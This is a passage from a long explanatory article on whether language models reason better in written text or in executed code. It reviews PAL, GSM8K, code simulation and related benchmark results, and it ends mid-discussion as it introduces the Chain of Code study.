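# Text versus code as ways for language models to reason: what gains from code show about text reasoning

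## Solving a problem in words and solving it in code

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. A language model can solve a mathematical word problem in two main ways. In text reasoning, which most papers call chain of thought, the model writes its steps in ordinary language and does every calculation itself. In program-aided reasoning, the model writes a program, usually in Python, and an interpreter computes the answer by running the program exactly as written.

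Both methods took their present form in 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that when a new question came after eight problems with worked solutions, very large models wrote out their own steps and got many more answers right. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the worked steps with short programs, and a very similar method, Program of Thoughts, appeared shortly afterwards. Programs tended to score higher. With the same model, PAL solved 72.0% of a standard set of school math problems, compared with 65.6% for text reasoning. Models may be better at working out how to solve a problem when they write code, or the gap may only reflect that computers are good at arithmetic.

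### One problem, both ways

Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. How much money does she have left? Both papers use this question as a worked example. The solution in words multiplies 5 by 3 to get 15, then subtracts 15 from 23 to get 8. A model writing this solution does not use a calculator. It writes "15" because it rates that token as a likely continuation of "5 × 3 =", and it produces "8" in the same way.

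A program for the same question, in the manner of PAL, looks like this:

```
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
left = money - spent
print(left)
```

The model stops after the last line of the program and never writes 15 or 8. The interpreter does both calculations and prints the answer. This is why the worked examples that Gao and colleagues show the model contain a question and a program but no answer, while those of Wei and colleagues contain the question, the steps and the answer.

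If Olivia starts with 4718203 dollars instead, the plan is the same, and so is 5 × 3 = 15, but the subtraction is riskier to do in text. The model has to write the answer, 4718188, from left to right, although the school method for subtraction works from right to left. Some models also receive the number in awkward pieces. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-rithmetic* how the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, which cuts text into tokens, splits digits into groups of three from the left. It would cut 4718203 into 471, 820 and 3, and the answer into 471, 818 and 8. So the model must account for the borrow from the units column when it turns 820 into 818, before it has written the last digit. If it misses the borrow, it writes 819, and the answer is ten dollars too high.

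Seven-digit numbers were a serious obstacle for the models of 2022. Later models find them fairly easy but still make mistakes on longer numbers. Bie and colleagues asked several frontier models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers, with 100 pairs at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without running code became markedly less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or getting a carry wrong in a column that added up to 9 or 10. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, which fits the tokenizer explanation. The prompt asked for just the answer, so these figures measure accuracy with little or no written working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports the same decline for much shorter numbers, with 97.7–99.6%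 of final answers right at two digits and lower accuracy at four and six.

If the large number had replaced the price of a bagel, the answer would have been negative, and language models can have trouble with negative answers. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that had been pretrained to predict text but not yet instruction-tuned to act as assistants. Several of them subtracted almost perfectly when the result was positive but got under 5% right when it was negative. Usually they gave the right digits and left off the minus sign. Instruction tuning mostly fixed this, and almost all the tuned versions scored above 90%.

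In the program, only the first line changes. Python subtracts whole numbers of any length exactly, so the subtraction that was risky in text is safe here. The model still has to copy seven digits from the question into the program, and if it miscopies one, the interpreter will subtract 15 from the wrong number. People make this mistake too. To show how they built a harder test set by swapping in large numbers, Gao and colleagues change Olivia's 23 dollars to 15687, but the matching line of code in their paper reads 15678. Bie and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it could run code, was far more accurate than the models working without code. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the tool's result.

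### The problem sets

Researchers measure both methods on shared sets of problems with known answers, which they call benchmarks. Five of them matter most here.

- GSM8K: Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected about 8,500 grade-school word problems, much like the bagel one, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- SVAMP: Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, varied existing problems for grade four and below, to catch solvers that rely on surface cues.
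- MathQA: Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *MathQA*, had crowd workers annotate some 37,000 multiple-choice problems, each with the sequence of operations that solves it.
- MATH: Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, took 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
- AIME: this contest for strong American high-school students, which the Mathematical Association of America, or MAA, runs, sets 15 questions in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

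### Formulation and execution

Solving a word problem involves formulation and execution. Formulation means turning the problem statement into the right sequence of operations. In Olivia's problem, that means multiplying the number of bagels by the price and subtracting the result from the money she had. Execution means carrying out those operations to get the answer.

People can be excellent at working out how to solve a problem and still slip in the arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues gave several university students 20 MATH problems each and an hour to solve them, calculating by hand. One student, a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved 18 and missed the other two only because of small arithmetic errors.

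Language models in 2022 were far from fitting that profile. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers that Google's model LaMDA had given to GSM8K questions while reasoning in text. In 8% of them, the steps were right and only a calculation was wrong. For example, one question asked how many thorns there are on three bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, and the model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, which is half the correct answer. In 54%, the reasoning needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misread the situation. In one question, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver, and the model subtracted 30 from 110 and gave 80 as the number of silver coins. The other answers had one wrong number in an otherwise sound step (16%) or left out a step (22%). Using an external calculator for the arithmetic raised the model's score only from 14.3% to 17.3%.

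So for a weak model, most of the loss came from formulation, which an interpreter can do little about. Wei and colleagues compared two sizes of another Google model, PaLM, and found that the larger one fixed many of the missing steps and misreadings. Slips in carrying out the steps should therefore make up a larger share of a stronger model's remaining errors, though the comparison does not measure that share.

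Two other arrangements are useful because they separate parts of the package. In code simulation, the model writes the bagel program and then works out its output itself, with no interpreter. In interleaved reasoning, often called tool-integrated reasoning, the model alternates between text and executed code and reads each result before it continues. It might run the multiplication, read 15, write in words that Olivia can afford the bagels, and only then write the subtraction. Gao and colleagues noted that PAL programs could run in pieces like this, but for simplicity they ran each program once, at the end. The survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the whole field in much the same way, into programs that run once, mixtures of code and language, and code-like plans that are never run.

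### Why a higher score for code is ambiguous

If a model solves more GSM8K problems with programs than with words, someone who only wants correct answers can use the programs. But the higher score doesn't show what is wrong with reasoning in words, because switching to code changes several things at once.

The most visible difference is the language of the solution. A program has to name its quantities and spell out each operation precisely. But a PAL program's quality also depends partly on the English in its variable names. Gao and colleagues replaced these names with single letters, so that in the bagel program `money` became `a` and `bagels` became `b`. The change makes no difference to the interpreter, yet the solve rate across their math problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for text reasoning.

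Switching from text to code also changes what executes the solution. This is the main criticism that Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) make of earlier comparisons in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* Those comparisons set text executed by the model against code executed by a machine, so they cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the machine. The paper connects the two with code simulation, in which the solution is in code, as in program-aided reasoning, but the model executes it, as in text reasoning.

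The gap between text and code also depends partly on how the developer mixed the training data. A model that writes Python draws on what it learned from programs, while a model that writes prose draws mostly on other data, and the amount of each differs from model to model. Gao and colleagues got their main results with Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on code. When they tried text-davinci-001, an OpenAI model that was weak at code, it solved 8.6% of GSM8K with programs and 26.5% with text. Its successor, text-davinci-002, solved 65.8% with programs and 46.9% with text. The gap measured on one model may therefore not hold for another.

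The fourth change is in how much the model's solutions vary. A model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so ten attempts at one problem can give ten different solutions. Prose has more ways than code to express the same idea. In a set of questions about rows of objects, Gao and colleagues found that text solutions referred to the right-most object as the fifth, third or last item, depending on the row, while the programs almost always used `objects[-1]`. Tong and colleagues build this intuition into their theory, in which text has all the incidental variation of code plus some of its own.

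Variety among samples matters because many studies allow more than one attempt per problem. They may take a majority vote or report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. A method can gain on one measure while losing on another, as Cobbe and colleagues found with text alone. As they trained a model longer on GSM8K, its accuracy with a single guess kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell sharply. If code makes samples more alike, its lead over text at one attempt may be a poor predictor of its lead at 100.

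### What "a capability text lacks" could mean

People sometimes conclude from such scores that code gives a model a capability that text lacks. That claim has three quite different readings.

A gain from code could mean that a model reasoning in text cannot formulate the problem. In the problem about Gretchen's coins, a model that goes wrong in prose might write code that defines two unknowns, sets their sum to 110 and their difference to 30, and calls a solver that returns 70 and 40. If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from writing the program. Most of it should then remain when the model has to simulate the program itself, and it should appear with small numbers as well as large ones.

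A different claim is that the model formulates the problem equally well in text but executes it unreliably, as in the Olivia problem with 4718203 dollars. If so, the benefit of code comes from the interpreter. The benefit should then disappear without the interpreter and grow with the size of the numbers, and a plain calculator should recover much of it. This reading is also the least damaging to text reasoning, since the model's plan is sound.

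The remaining possibility is that the model could execute the steps correctly in text, but not within its token budget, the maximum amount of text it may read and write on one problem. Since every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, a program can sometimes test all thousand candidates in a three-line loop, while a model working in words would have to write out each test. Such limits lend themselves to proof, and theorists have studied them. Experiments also show that the amount of text matters. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right on its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% on its maximal one, where a model writes much more before it answers. The model could multiply, but it needed more text to do so. More text was not always enough, since the same change raised its accuracy on standard deviations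 only from 3.8% to 34.4%.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model failed because it executed steps unreliably or because its token budget was too short. Bie and colleagues found that carry errors are roughly independent, so if each risky column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n such columns is correct with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. If the same holds for the steps of a longer calculation, a model with a 1% error rate per step would get through a hundred steps correctly about 37% of the time and five hundred steps less than 1% of the time. A bigger budget would let the model finish all five hundred steps, but the answer would be no more reliable unless the model spent some of the extra tokens on checking.

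How a study scores unfinished answers matters for the same reason. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* excludes responses that reached its 2,048-token limit, so its accuracy figures measure execution only in finished answers. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have mixed arithmetic errors with failures caused by the token limit.

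## Accuracy of text and code on the same problems

Models were writing programs for word problems before researchers had a good way of getting them to reason in text. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested Google models of up to 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on MathQA, after translating its annotated solutions into short Python programs. In one question, two people 15 km apart start walking towards each other at 4pm, at 2 and 3 km per hour. To find when they meet, the model's program adds the speeds, divides 15 by the total and adds the result to 4. With four worked examples in the prompt, the largest model solved 33.4% of the problems. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, raised that to 81.2%.

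Both figures are generous because Austin and colleagues drew many programs for each problem and counted it as solved if any of them was right (pass@k). They had also dropped 45% of the problems beforehand because the annotated program did not produce the stated answer. They reported no text scores, but they did compare Python with MathQA's own small formula language. With worked examples alone, the largest model solved only half as many problems in the formula language (16.7%) as in Python. After fine-tuning, accuracy was slightly higher in the formula language, at 83.8%. Familiarity with a notation can therefore change a model's score a great deal, and enough training can make up for a lack of it.

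The first large gap between text and code appeared in university mathematics. *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used 25 questions from each of seven courses at MIT and Columbia, leaving out any that needed an image or a proof. Codex wrote programs that solved 71% of the questions without worked examples and 81% with examples. GPT-3, reasoning in text, solved 18.8% without examples, and 30.8% with examples and a prompt to think step by step.

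Much of that 50-point gap comes from a difference between models, since text-davinci-002 wrote the text solutions and Codex wrote the programs. When Gao and colleagues later had both models reason in text on GSM8K, Codex scored about 19 points higher.

The 81% also depends on using the correct answers to decide when to try again, as Davis (2022) suspected in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems*. Drori and colleagues report that when a program did not output the correct answer, they added another solved example to the prompt and tried again, with up to five examples. The 71% does not depend on these retries, so it is the fairer figure.

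Davis also objected that SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, did the mathematics, while the neural network's job was to turn the question into the right SymPy call. One question asked for a derivative "using the definition of a derivative", which means working it out as a limit, but the program called SymPy's built-in differentiation. In another case, the program computed an expression, ignored it and printed that the series converges, which happened to be right. The interpreter only multiplies and subtracts in the bagel problem, but with SymPy it does most of what a student would call solving the problem. The line between formulation and execution therefore depends on which libraries the program can use.

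### The lead that PAL measured

Gao and colleagues made a much cleaner comparison, using Codex and the same example questions in the prompt for both methods. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, their program method, PAL, scored 72.0% and text scored 65.6%, a difference of 6.4 points, or about 84 questions. PAL also scored higher on all seven other sets of math problems, by 2.7 to 7.0 points on six of them and by 38 points on a version of GSM8K with very large numbers.

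On easy problem sets, a lead in percentage points can understate the benefit of code. On MultiArith, a set of simple multi-step questions, text solved 95.9% and programs solved 99.2%. Using programs therefore removed four-fifths of the errors with a lead of 3.3 points, while the larger lead on GSM8K removed less than a fifth.

Outside mathematics, code helped most when the model had to keep track of a list. When asked, for example, to count the vegetables in a list of furniture, appliances and food, Codex was right 96.7% of the time with programs and 73.0% with text. On questions about rows of colored objects, accuracy with text fell as the rows grew longer, while accuracy with programs stayed close to 100%.

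Code's lead over text on GSM8K shrank when Gao and colleagues sampled 40 solutions to each question and took the most common answer. Programs then solved 80.4% of the questions and text 78.0%, a difference of about 32 questions. Voting helps most when the wrong answers differ from one another. Arithmetic errors probably vary more than misreadings do, because a model that misreads a question once may well misread it the same way again. If so, voting corrects some of the errors that an interpreter prevents, but it takes 40 times as many samples.

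Which method led, and by how much, also depended heavily on the model. Text was well ahead on text-davinci-001, but programs had taken a large lead by text-davinci-002. That lead shrank to 4.5 points on text-davinci-003 (69.8% to 65.3%), as text gained 18.4 points over the previous version and programs gained 4.0.

### Models trained on each form

A prompted model relies on what it learned about prose and Python in training, and it may have learned one better than the other. In *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*, Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023) reduced this difference by fine-tuning copies of the same model on solutions in each form. They used Galactica, a model trained on scientific writing and code, in sizes of 6.7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

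The programs came in three styles. The first used descriptive variable names taken from the question, much like PAL. The second used abstract names such as `v1` and `v2`, with an English comment explaining each line. The third used abstract names without comments. With one attempt per problem and programs in Python, the 30-billion-parameter model solved the following percentages of problems.

| Form of solution | GSM8K | MathQA | SVAMP |
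|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 57.4 | 66.6 | 70.1 |
| Program, abstract names, no comments | 65.8 | 66.0 | 73.9 |
| Program, abstract names, comments | 68.7 | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Program, descriptive names | 68.3 | 67.2 | 80.4 |

Programs were clearly more accurate than text on GSM8K and SVAMP, and programs with some English in them did better than those without. Jie and colleagues also trained models to write programs in Wolfram Language, which has many built-in mathematical functions, but these mostly scored slightly lower than the Python programs. The smaller model gained more from code. On GSM8K, descriptive Python programs beat text by 16.1 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 10.9 points at 30 billion.

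That 10.9-point lead shrinks or reverses under other ways of scoring. When Jie and colleagues took a majority vote over many samples, the same 30-billion-parameter model solved 69.8% of GSM8K in text and 72.3% with descriptive Python, a 2.5-point lead for code. When they trained a second model to pick the best solution from the samples, code led by 5.2 points. Across 100 samples per question, 58.0% of the text solutions and 67.6% of the programs were right. But text led on pass@100, the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 samples was correct, with 94.3% compared with 91.0% for programs.

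On MathQA, voting instead widened descriptive Python's lead over text for the 30-billion-parameter model, from 0.6 points with one attempt to 7.8. MathQA is multiple choice, and about a third of the programs (measured for Wolfram) produced no valid answer, for example because the result matched none of the options. Jie and colleagues discarded those samples before voting. Text solutions nearly always named an option, even when the reasoning was wrong, so their bad samples stayed in the vote.

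Guessing probably helps text even when there is only one attempt. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo solved 60.6% of MathQA in text and 45.5% with descriptive Python programs, though programs did better on GSM8K and SVAMP. Jie and colleagues attribute text's lead on MathQA partly to guessing. If a third of GPT-3.5's programs also gave no answer, guessing blindly among the five options on those problems would add about seven points, less than half of the 15-point gap.

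### ChatGPT and GPT-4

By 2023, text had caught up with code on GSM8K. *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared text reasoning with PAL on Codex, ChatGPT and GPT-4, using seven sets of arithmetic problems and one of questions about dates. On GSM8K, Codex scored 64.4% with text and 71.5% with programs, almost the same as Gao and colleagues had found. ChatGPT scored 80.8% with text and 79.2% with programs, and GPT-4 scored 94.6% and 94.0%.

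The other sets show the same change. Programs were more accurate than text on seven of the eight sets with Codex, but on only one with ChatGPT. With GPT-4, programs and text were each more accurate on four.

Many of these leads are small. On GSM8K, text leads code by about eight questions out of 1,319 with GPT-4 and by about 21 with ChatGPT. The choice of prompt can easily make a bigger difference. Jie and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the ChatGPT result, but got opposite results. Jie and colleagues found programs ahead by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 5.4 on SVAMP, while Zhao and colleagues found text ahead by 1.6 and 2.7.

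With ChatGPT, voting widened text's lead over programs. Over 15 samples, text reached 87.4% and programs 82.4%. Raising the number of samples to 80 barely helped either, so programs levelled off about five points below text. With Codex, voting had only narrowed the gap. Zhao and colleagues sampled the two methods with different amounts of randomness, which may account for part of the difference.

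The next table lists the GSM8K scores for one attempt, ordered by each model's text score. A positive difference means that the model scored higher with programs.

| Model | Text | Code | Difference | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.0 | 13.7 | −1.3 | Zhao and colleagues |
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 | Gao and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.0 | 33.3 | +4.3 | Zhao and colleagues |
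| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 | Gao and colleagues |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 | Gao and colleagues |
| Codex | 65.6 | 72.0 | +6.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 | 78.0 | +2.7 | Jie and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 80.8 | 79.2 | −1.6 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 94.0 | −0.6 | Zhao and colleagues |

Meta's two Llama 2 models answered only 600 of the questions, and the prompts differ between studies, so the small differences don't mean much. But the overall pattern is fairly clear. Text is ahead on the weakest models and slightly ahead on the strongest, and programs are ahead in between. A weak model often can't write a program that works. A strong one rarely makes mistakes in GSM8K's arithmetic, so an interpreter has little to fix. The arithmetic is easy, and Gao and colleagues cite a finding that half the numbers in the questions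 are whole numbers from 0 to 8.

### Harder problems and other kinds of task

Competition mathematics leaves more room for improvement, and by 2025 code could also be compared with a new kind of text reasoning, that of reasoning models. Developers train these language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, until the models write long chains of reasoning in text. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary model with access to code could match a reasoning model in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*.

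CodeAdapt is a form of interleaved reasoning in which the model has up to ten turns and doesn't have to write any code. The prompt includes two worked examples that the model produced itself. To get them, the model attempts five practice problems several times, and the procedure keeps the solutions that help the model most on the other practice problems.

The largest test of the separate ingredients used DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared it with R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it. The scores are percentages of problems solved, except on the creativity task, where they measure how different the model's chosen words are from each other.

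| Task | V3, text | V3, text and examples | V3, code | V3, code and examples (CodeAdapt) | R1, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 35.6 | 31.3 | 42.4 | 56.7 | 36.2 |
| Collie (writing under constraints) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 54.9 | 77.9 | 41.0 |
| MuSR (reading comprehension) | 55.1 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 69.5 | 51.3 |
| Creativity (unrelated words) | 76.3 | 81.9 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 78.2 |
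| Typos (correcting spelling) | 50.2 | 66.2 | 64.0 | 80.4 | 48.4 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 22.1 | 50.5 | 12.6 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34.1 | 32.9 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 70.6 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 51.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

On AIME, CodeAdapt raised V3's accuracy from 34.1% to 40.0%, or five more problems out of 85. Code without the examples did slightly better, at 43.5%. R1 reached 70.6% without code, so training the model to reason at length in text raised accuracy about six times as much as CodeAdapt did. However, CodeAdapt used 43% fewer output tokens than R1, averaged over the tasks.

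On AIME, CodeAdapt raised the accuracy of Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, from 58.8% to 74.1%, almost level with its reasoning version at 75.3%. It raised the older Qwen 2.5 Coder from 10.6% to 37.6%, still far below the reasoning model QwQ at 75.3%.

Countdown asks the model to reach a target using each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once. A program can search for a combination, yet V3 did worse with code (12.6%) than in text (22.1%). The examples raised its accuracy with code to 71.6%, which suggests that an interpreter doesn't help much until the model finds a good program to run.

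CodeAdapt did best against R1 at following instructions. On IFBench, which checks whether a reply meets precise requirements about its wording and format, CodeAdapt scored 56.7%, R1 36.2% and plain V3 35.6%. Examples without code didn't help. The gain differs from PAL's because the program usually doesn't produce the answer. In a problem from Collie, the model had to write a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a given word. It drafted the paragraph, ran code to check the endings, found a mistake and rewrote the sentence. Python can easily count and match words exactly, which language models often get wrong.

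The MuSR results suggest that not every gain comes from code. CodeAdapt raised V3's score there by 14.4 points, but when Zhang and colleagues looked at how another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, worked through the tasks, they found that it rarely used code on MuSR. If V3 behaved similarly, most of its improvement must have come from something else in CodeAdapt, perhaps the chance to work over several turns. MuSR also has only 59 test problems, so a few lucky answers could account for several points.

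The comparison between V3 and R1 is also incomplete. R1 did not get an interpreter, so the study can't show how much code adds to a model that already reasons well in text. The study's four model pairs are not all closely matched either, since it compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking, which belongs to a later generation.

### Scores with and without tools

Developers of newer models sometimes publish scores with and without tools on the same benchmark. Comparing these scores can help show what code adds, but on AIME the scores without tools are now so high that code has little room to improve them. According to OpenAI's figures in The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 answered every question from the 2025 contest correctly without tools, and GPT-5.1 had already scored 94.0%.

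Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, still leaves models room to improve. R&D World (2026) compiled scores from OpenAI and Anthropic documents, and the software company Vellum reproduced a later table from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | R&D World |
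| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | Vellum |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | Vellum |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | Vellum |

The benefit of tools mostly falls as the score without them rises, much as the benefit of programs fell on GSM8K. But these pairs don't isolate the effect of code, because "tools" on this exam usually means web search as well as a Python interpreter, and a model can gain points by looking up obscure facts. Separating the two would require a score for a model with an interpreter and no search, which neither table has.

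Some announcements don't give scores both with and without tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and no score without them. It gives a single figure of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. As frontier models start to use tools routinely, fewer published scores measure what they can do in text alone.

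### What a gap in accuracy leaves open

A lead for code doesn't identify its cause, because accuracy depends on both formulation and execution. If a model formulates a problem correctly with probability *f* and then executes the solution correctly with probability *e*, its accuracy is *f* × *e*, leaving aside lucky answers. For programs, *e* is 1 because the interpreter runs the program exactly as written. So PAL's 72.0% on GSM8K means that Codex wrote a correct program for about 72% of the questions.

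For text, the score gives only the product *f* × *e* = 0.656. If Codex made no slips in executing its text solutions, it formulated 65.6% of the problems correctly, and code helped it formulate more. It might instead have formulated 72% correctly, as it did in code, and spoiled about 9% of those solutions with slips. Or it might have formulated 80% correctly, more than in code, and spoiled 18% of them. The 6.4-point gap is consistent with all three cases.

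Gao and colleagues report that, in earlier work, adding a calculator to text reasoning raised Codex's GSM8K score by 2.3 points, about a third of PAL's gain. Some of code's benefit therefore comes from correct arithmetic. The other two-thirds could come from better formulation or from avoiding execution errors that a calculator doesn't catch, such as copying the wrong number from one line to the next.

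A lead for text is easier to interpret. Since *e* can't be more than 1, ChatGPT's 80.8% in text means that it formulated at least 80.8% of the questions correctly, compared with about 79.2% in code. So text was at least as good as code for formulating problems in that experiment. This might not hold if the model remembered some answers from its training data or reached some right answers by wrong steps, and code led with the prompts that Jie and colleagues used. But the result is evidence against the idea that writing code generally makes a model better at formulating problems.

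Text and code can also get equal scores while differing on many questions. Zhao and colleagues easily found 50 GSM8K questions that ChatGPT got right only in text and 50 that it got right only with a program. A gap of 1.6 points is the net result of gains and losses like these.

Measuring *f* and *e* separately requires changing one while holding the other fixed. The simplest way is code simulation, which removes the interpreter. When Gao and colleagues tried this with PAL, its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%.

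## Experiments that separate writing code from running it

PAL's score fell to 23.2% without an interpreter, which suggests that code helps only because a computer runs it. The same model, Codex, scored 65.6% when reasoning in text, also without a computer to do the arithmetic, so something else must explain the gap.

The prompt caused much of the difficulty. Gao and colleagues added the answer as a final line to each of their usual worked examples. For example, a program about a boy who has five toys and gets two from each parent ends with `return result`, and the next line is `ans = 9`. Codex followed this pattern, so it had to write the final number straight after the program, without first working out the value of any variable. Writing a program first raised its score by only 3.5 points from the 19.7% it scored when answering with no reasoning.

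When a model reasons in text, it writes down its intermediate results. After writing "5 × 3 = 15", for example, it can refer back to the 15 in a later subtraction. A fair comparison would let a model write as much when it simulates a program as when it reasons in text.

### The three-route experiment

Tong and colleagues set up such a comparison on 40 algorithmic tasks. They collected three answers to every problem from each model.

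1. Text reasoning: the prompt forbids code and asks the model for a written rationale and then an answer.
2. Code simulation: the prompt asks for a Python function, then for written reasoning about what the function does, and then for an answer.
3. Program-aided reasoning: a Python interpreter runs the function that the model wrote for the simulation, unchanged.

Suppose a problem gives the distances between some cities and asks for the shortest round trip. In text reasoning, the model compares routes in words. In code simulation, it writes a function that searches the routes, then tries to carry out the search itself. In program-aided reasoning, Python runs the function. Code simulation therefore differs from program-aided reasoning only in what executes the program, and from text reasoning mainly in the language of the solution.

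The tasks come from two existing benchmarks and a set that Tong and colleagues wrote. They cover arithmetic, sorting, geometry, algorithms on strings and networks, and hard optimization problems like the round trip. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral from Mistral, GPT-4o mini, and Claude Haiku 4.5.

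Text reasoning solved 17.21% of the problems, code simulation 17.37% and running the code 48.84%. Tong and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the problems at random and recomputing the gaps. Simulation led text by 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61), so the true difference could easily be zero. Running the code led simulation by 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71).

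Code's lead over text almost disappeared without the interpreter, which suggests that writing code did little to help these models formulate the problems. As the problems grew, for example when the numbers got longer, text and simulation both got worse, while running the code stayed far ahead. The pattern held for all six models. The largest difference between text and simulation was 1.2 points, for GPT-4o mini, which did slightly better in text. The smallest gain from running the code was about 23 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

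### Where simulation loses its points

Python runs each program, and the model also simulates it. Tong and colleagues report that only the Python run gave the right answer in 33.08% of cases, and only the simulation did in 1.61%. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Right when run | Wrong when run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when simulated | 15.76 | 1.61 | 17.37 |
| Wrong when simulated | 33.08 | 49.55 | 82.63 |
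| Total | 48.84 | 51.16 | 100 |

They express the same thing as a formula for the extra errors, or risk, that simulation brings. Let *c* be the share of programs that give the right answer when Python runs them. Let *s* be the probability that the model gets the wrong answer from a correct program, and *r* the probability that it gets the right answer from a faulty one. The extra risk of simulation is then

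*c* × *s* − (1 − *c*) × *r*

Here *c* is 0.4884, *s* is 0.677 and *r* is 0.0315. The share of answers the model spoils is 0.3308, and the share it rescues is 0.0161. The difference is 0.3147, which matches the measured gap of 31.47 points.

A model that had written a correct program got the wrong answer from it about two times in three. It rarely made up for the errors in a faulty program and reached the right answer. The 1.61% is an upper limit on how often it did so, because a model can ignore its program and answer directly from the question.

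Formulation also failed often, since 51.16% of the programs did not give the right answer even when Python ran them. Among the failures that Tong and colleagues classified, about 70% ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The others had syntax errors, crashed or took too long. Execution still limited the score more. Fixing execution alone raised the score from 17% to 49%, while formulating every problem correctly but executing the programs as unreliably as before would have raised it to only about 32%.

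### Turning programs back into prose

A model could score the same with text and simulation even if it formulated problems worse in text, as long as it executed its text solutions more reliably. Tong and colleagues therefore tried to compare the content of the two kinds of solution.

In one experiment, a model received a question alone, followed by text reasoning, or followed by a prose translation of a program. The model that wrote the program also translated it. If programs lacked something useful that text reasoning contains, the translations should have helped less than the text reasoning.

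Both kinds of prose raised accuracy, and Tong and colleagues found no significant difference between them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, translated programs trailed text reasoning with every version of the translation prompt, by 4.5 to 13.3 points. The model scored 39.0% on the question alone, 56.5% with text reasoning and 52.0% with a translated program, using a translation prompt with ten examples. On a smaller sample, translation prompts with zero to five examples gave scores between 42.4% and 50.0%, while text reasoning gave 55.7%.

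This shortfall could arise even if the program was as good a plan as the text. Text reasoning contains results such as "5 × 3 = 15", and often the final answer, whereas a program contains only the instruction to multiply, so a faithful translation would leave those results out. The improvement with more examples suggests that the translator's skill also matters. The test shows that prose made from a program keeps most of the benefit of text reasoning, about 13 of 17.5 points for Haiku, but it doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

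### How much working the prompt allows

Code simulation matched text in this experiment but scored 42 points below it in the PAL test. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) helps explain the difference because it varied the amount of working while keeping the model and problems the same.

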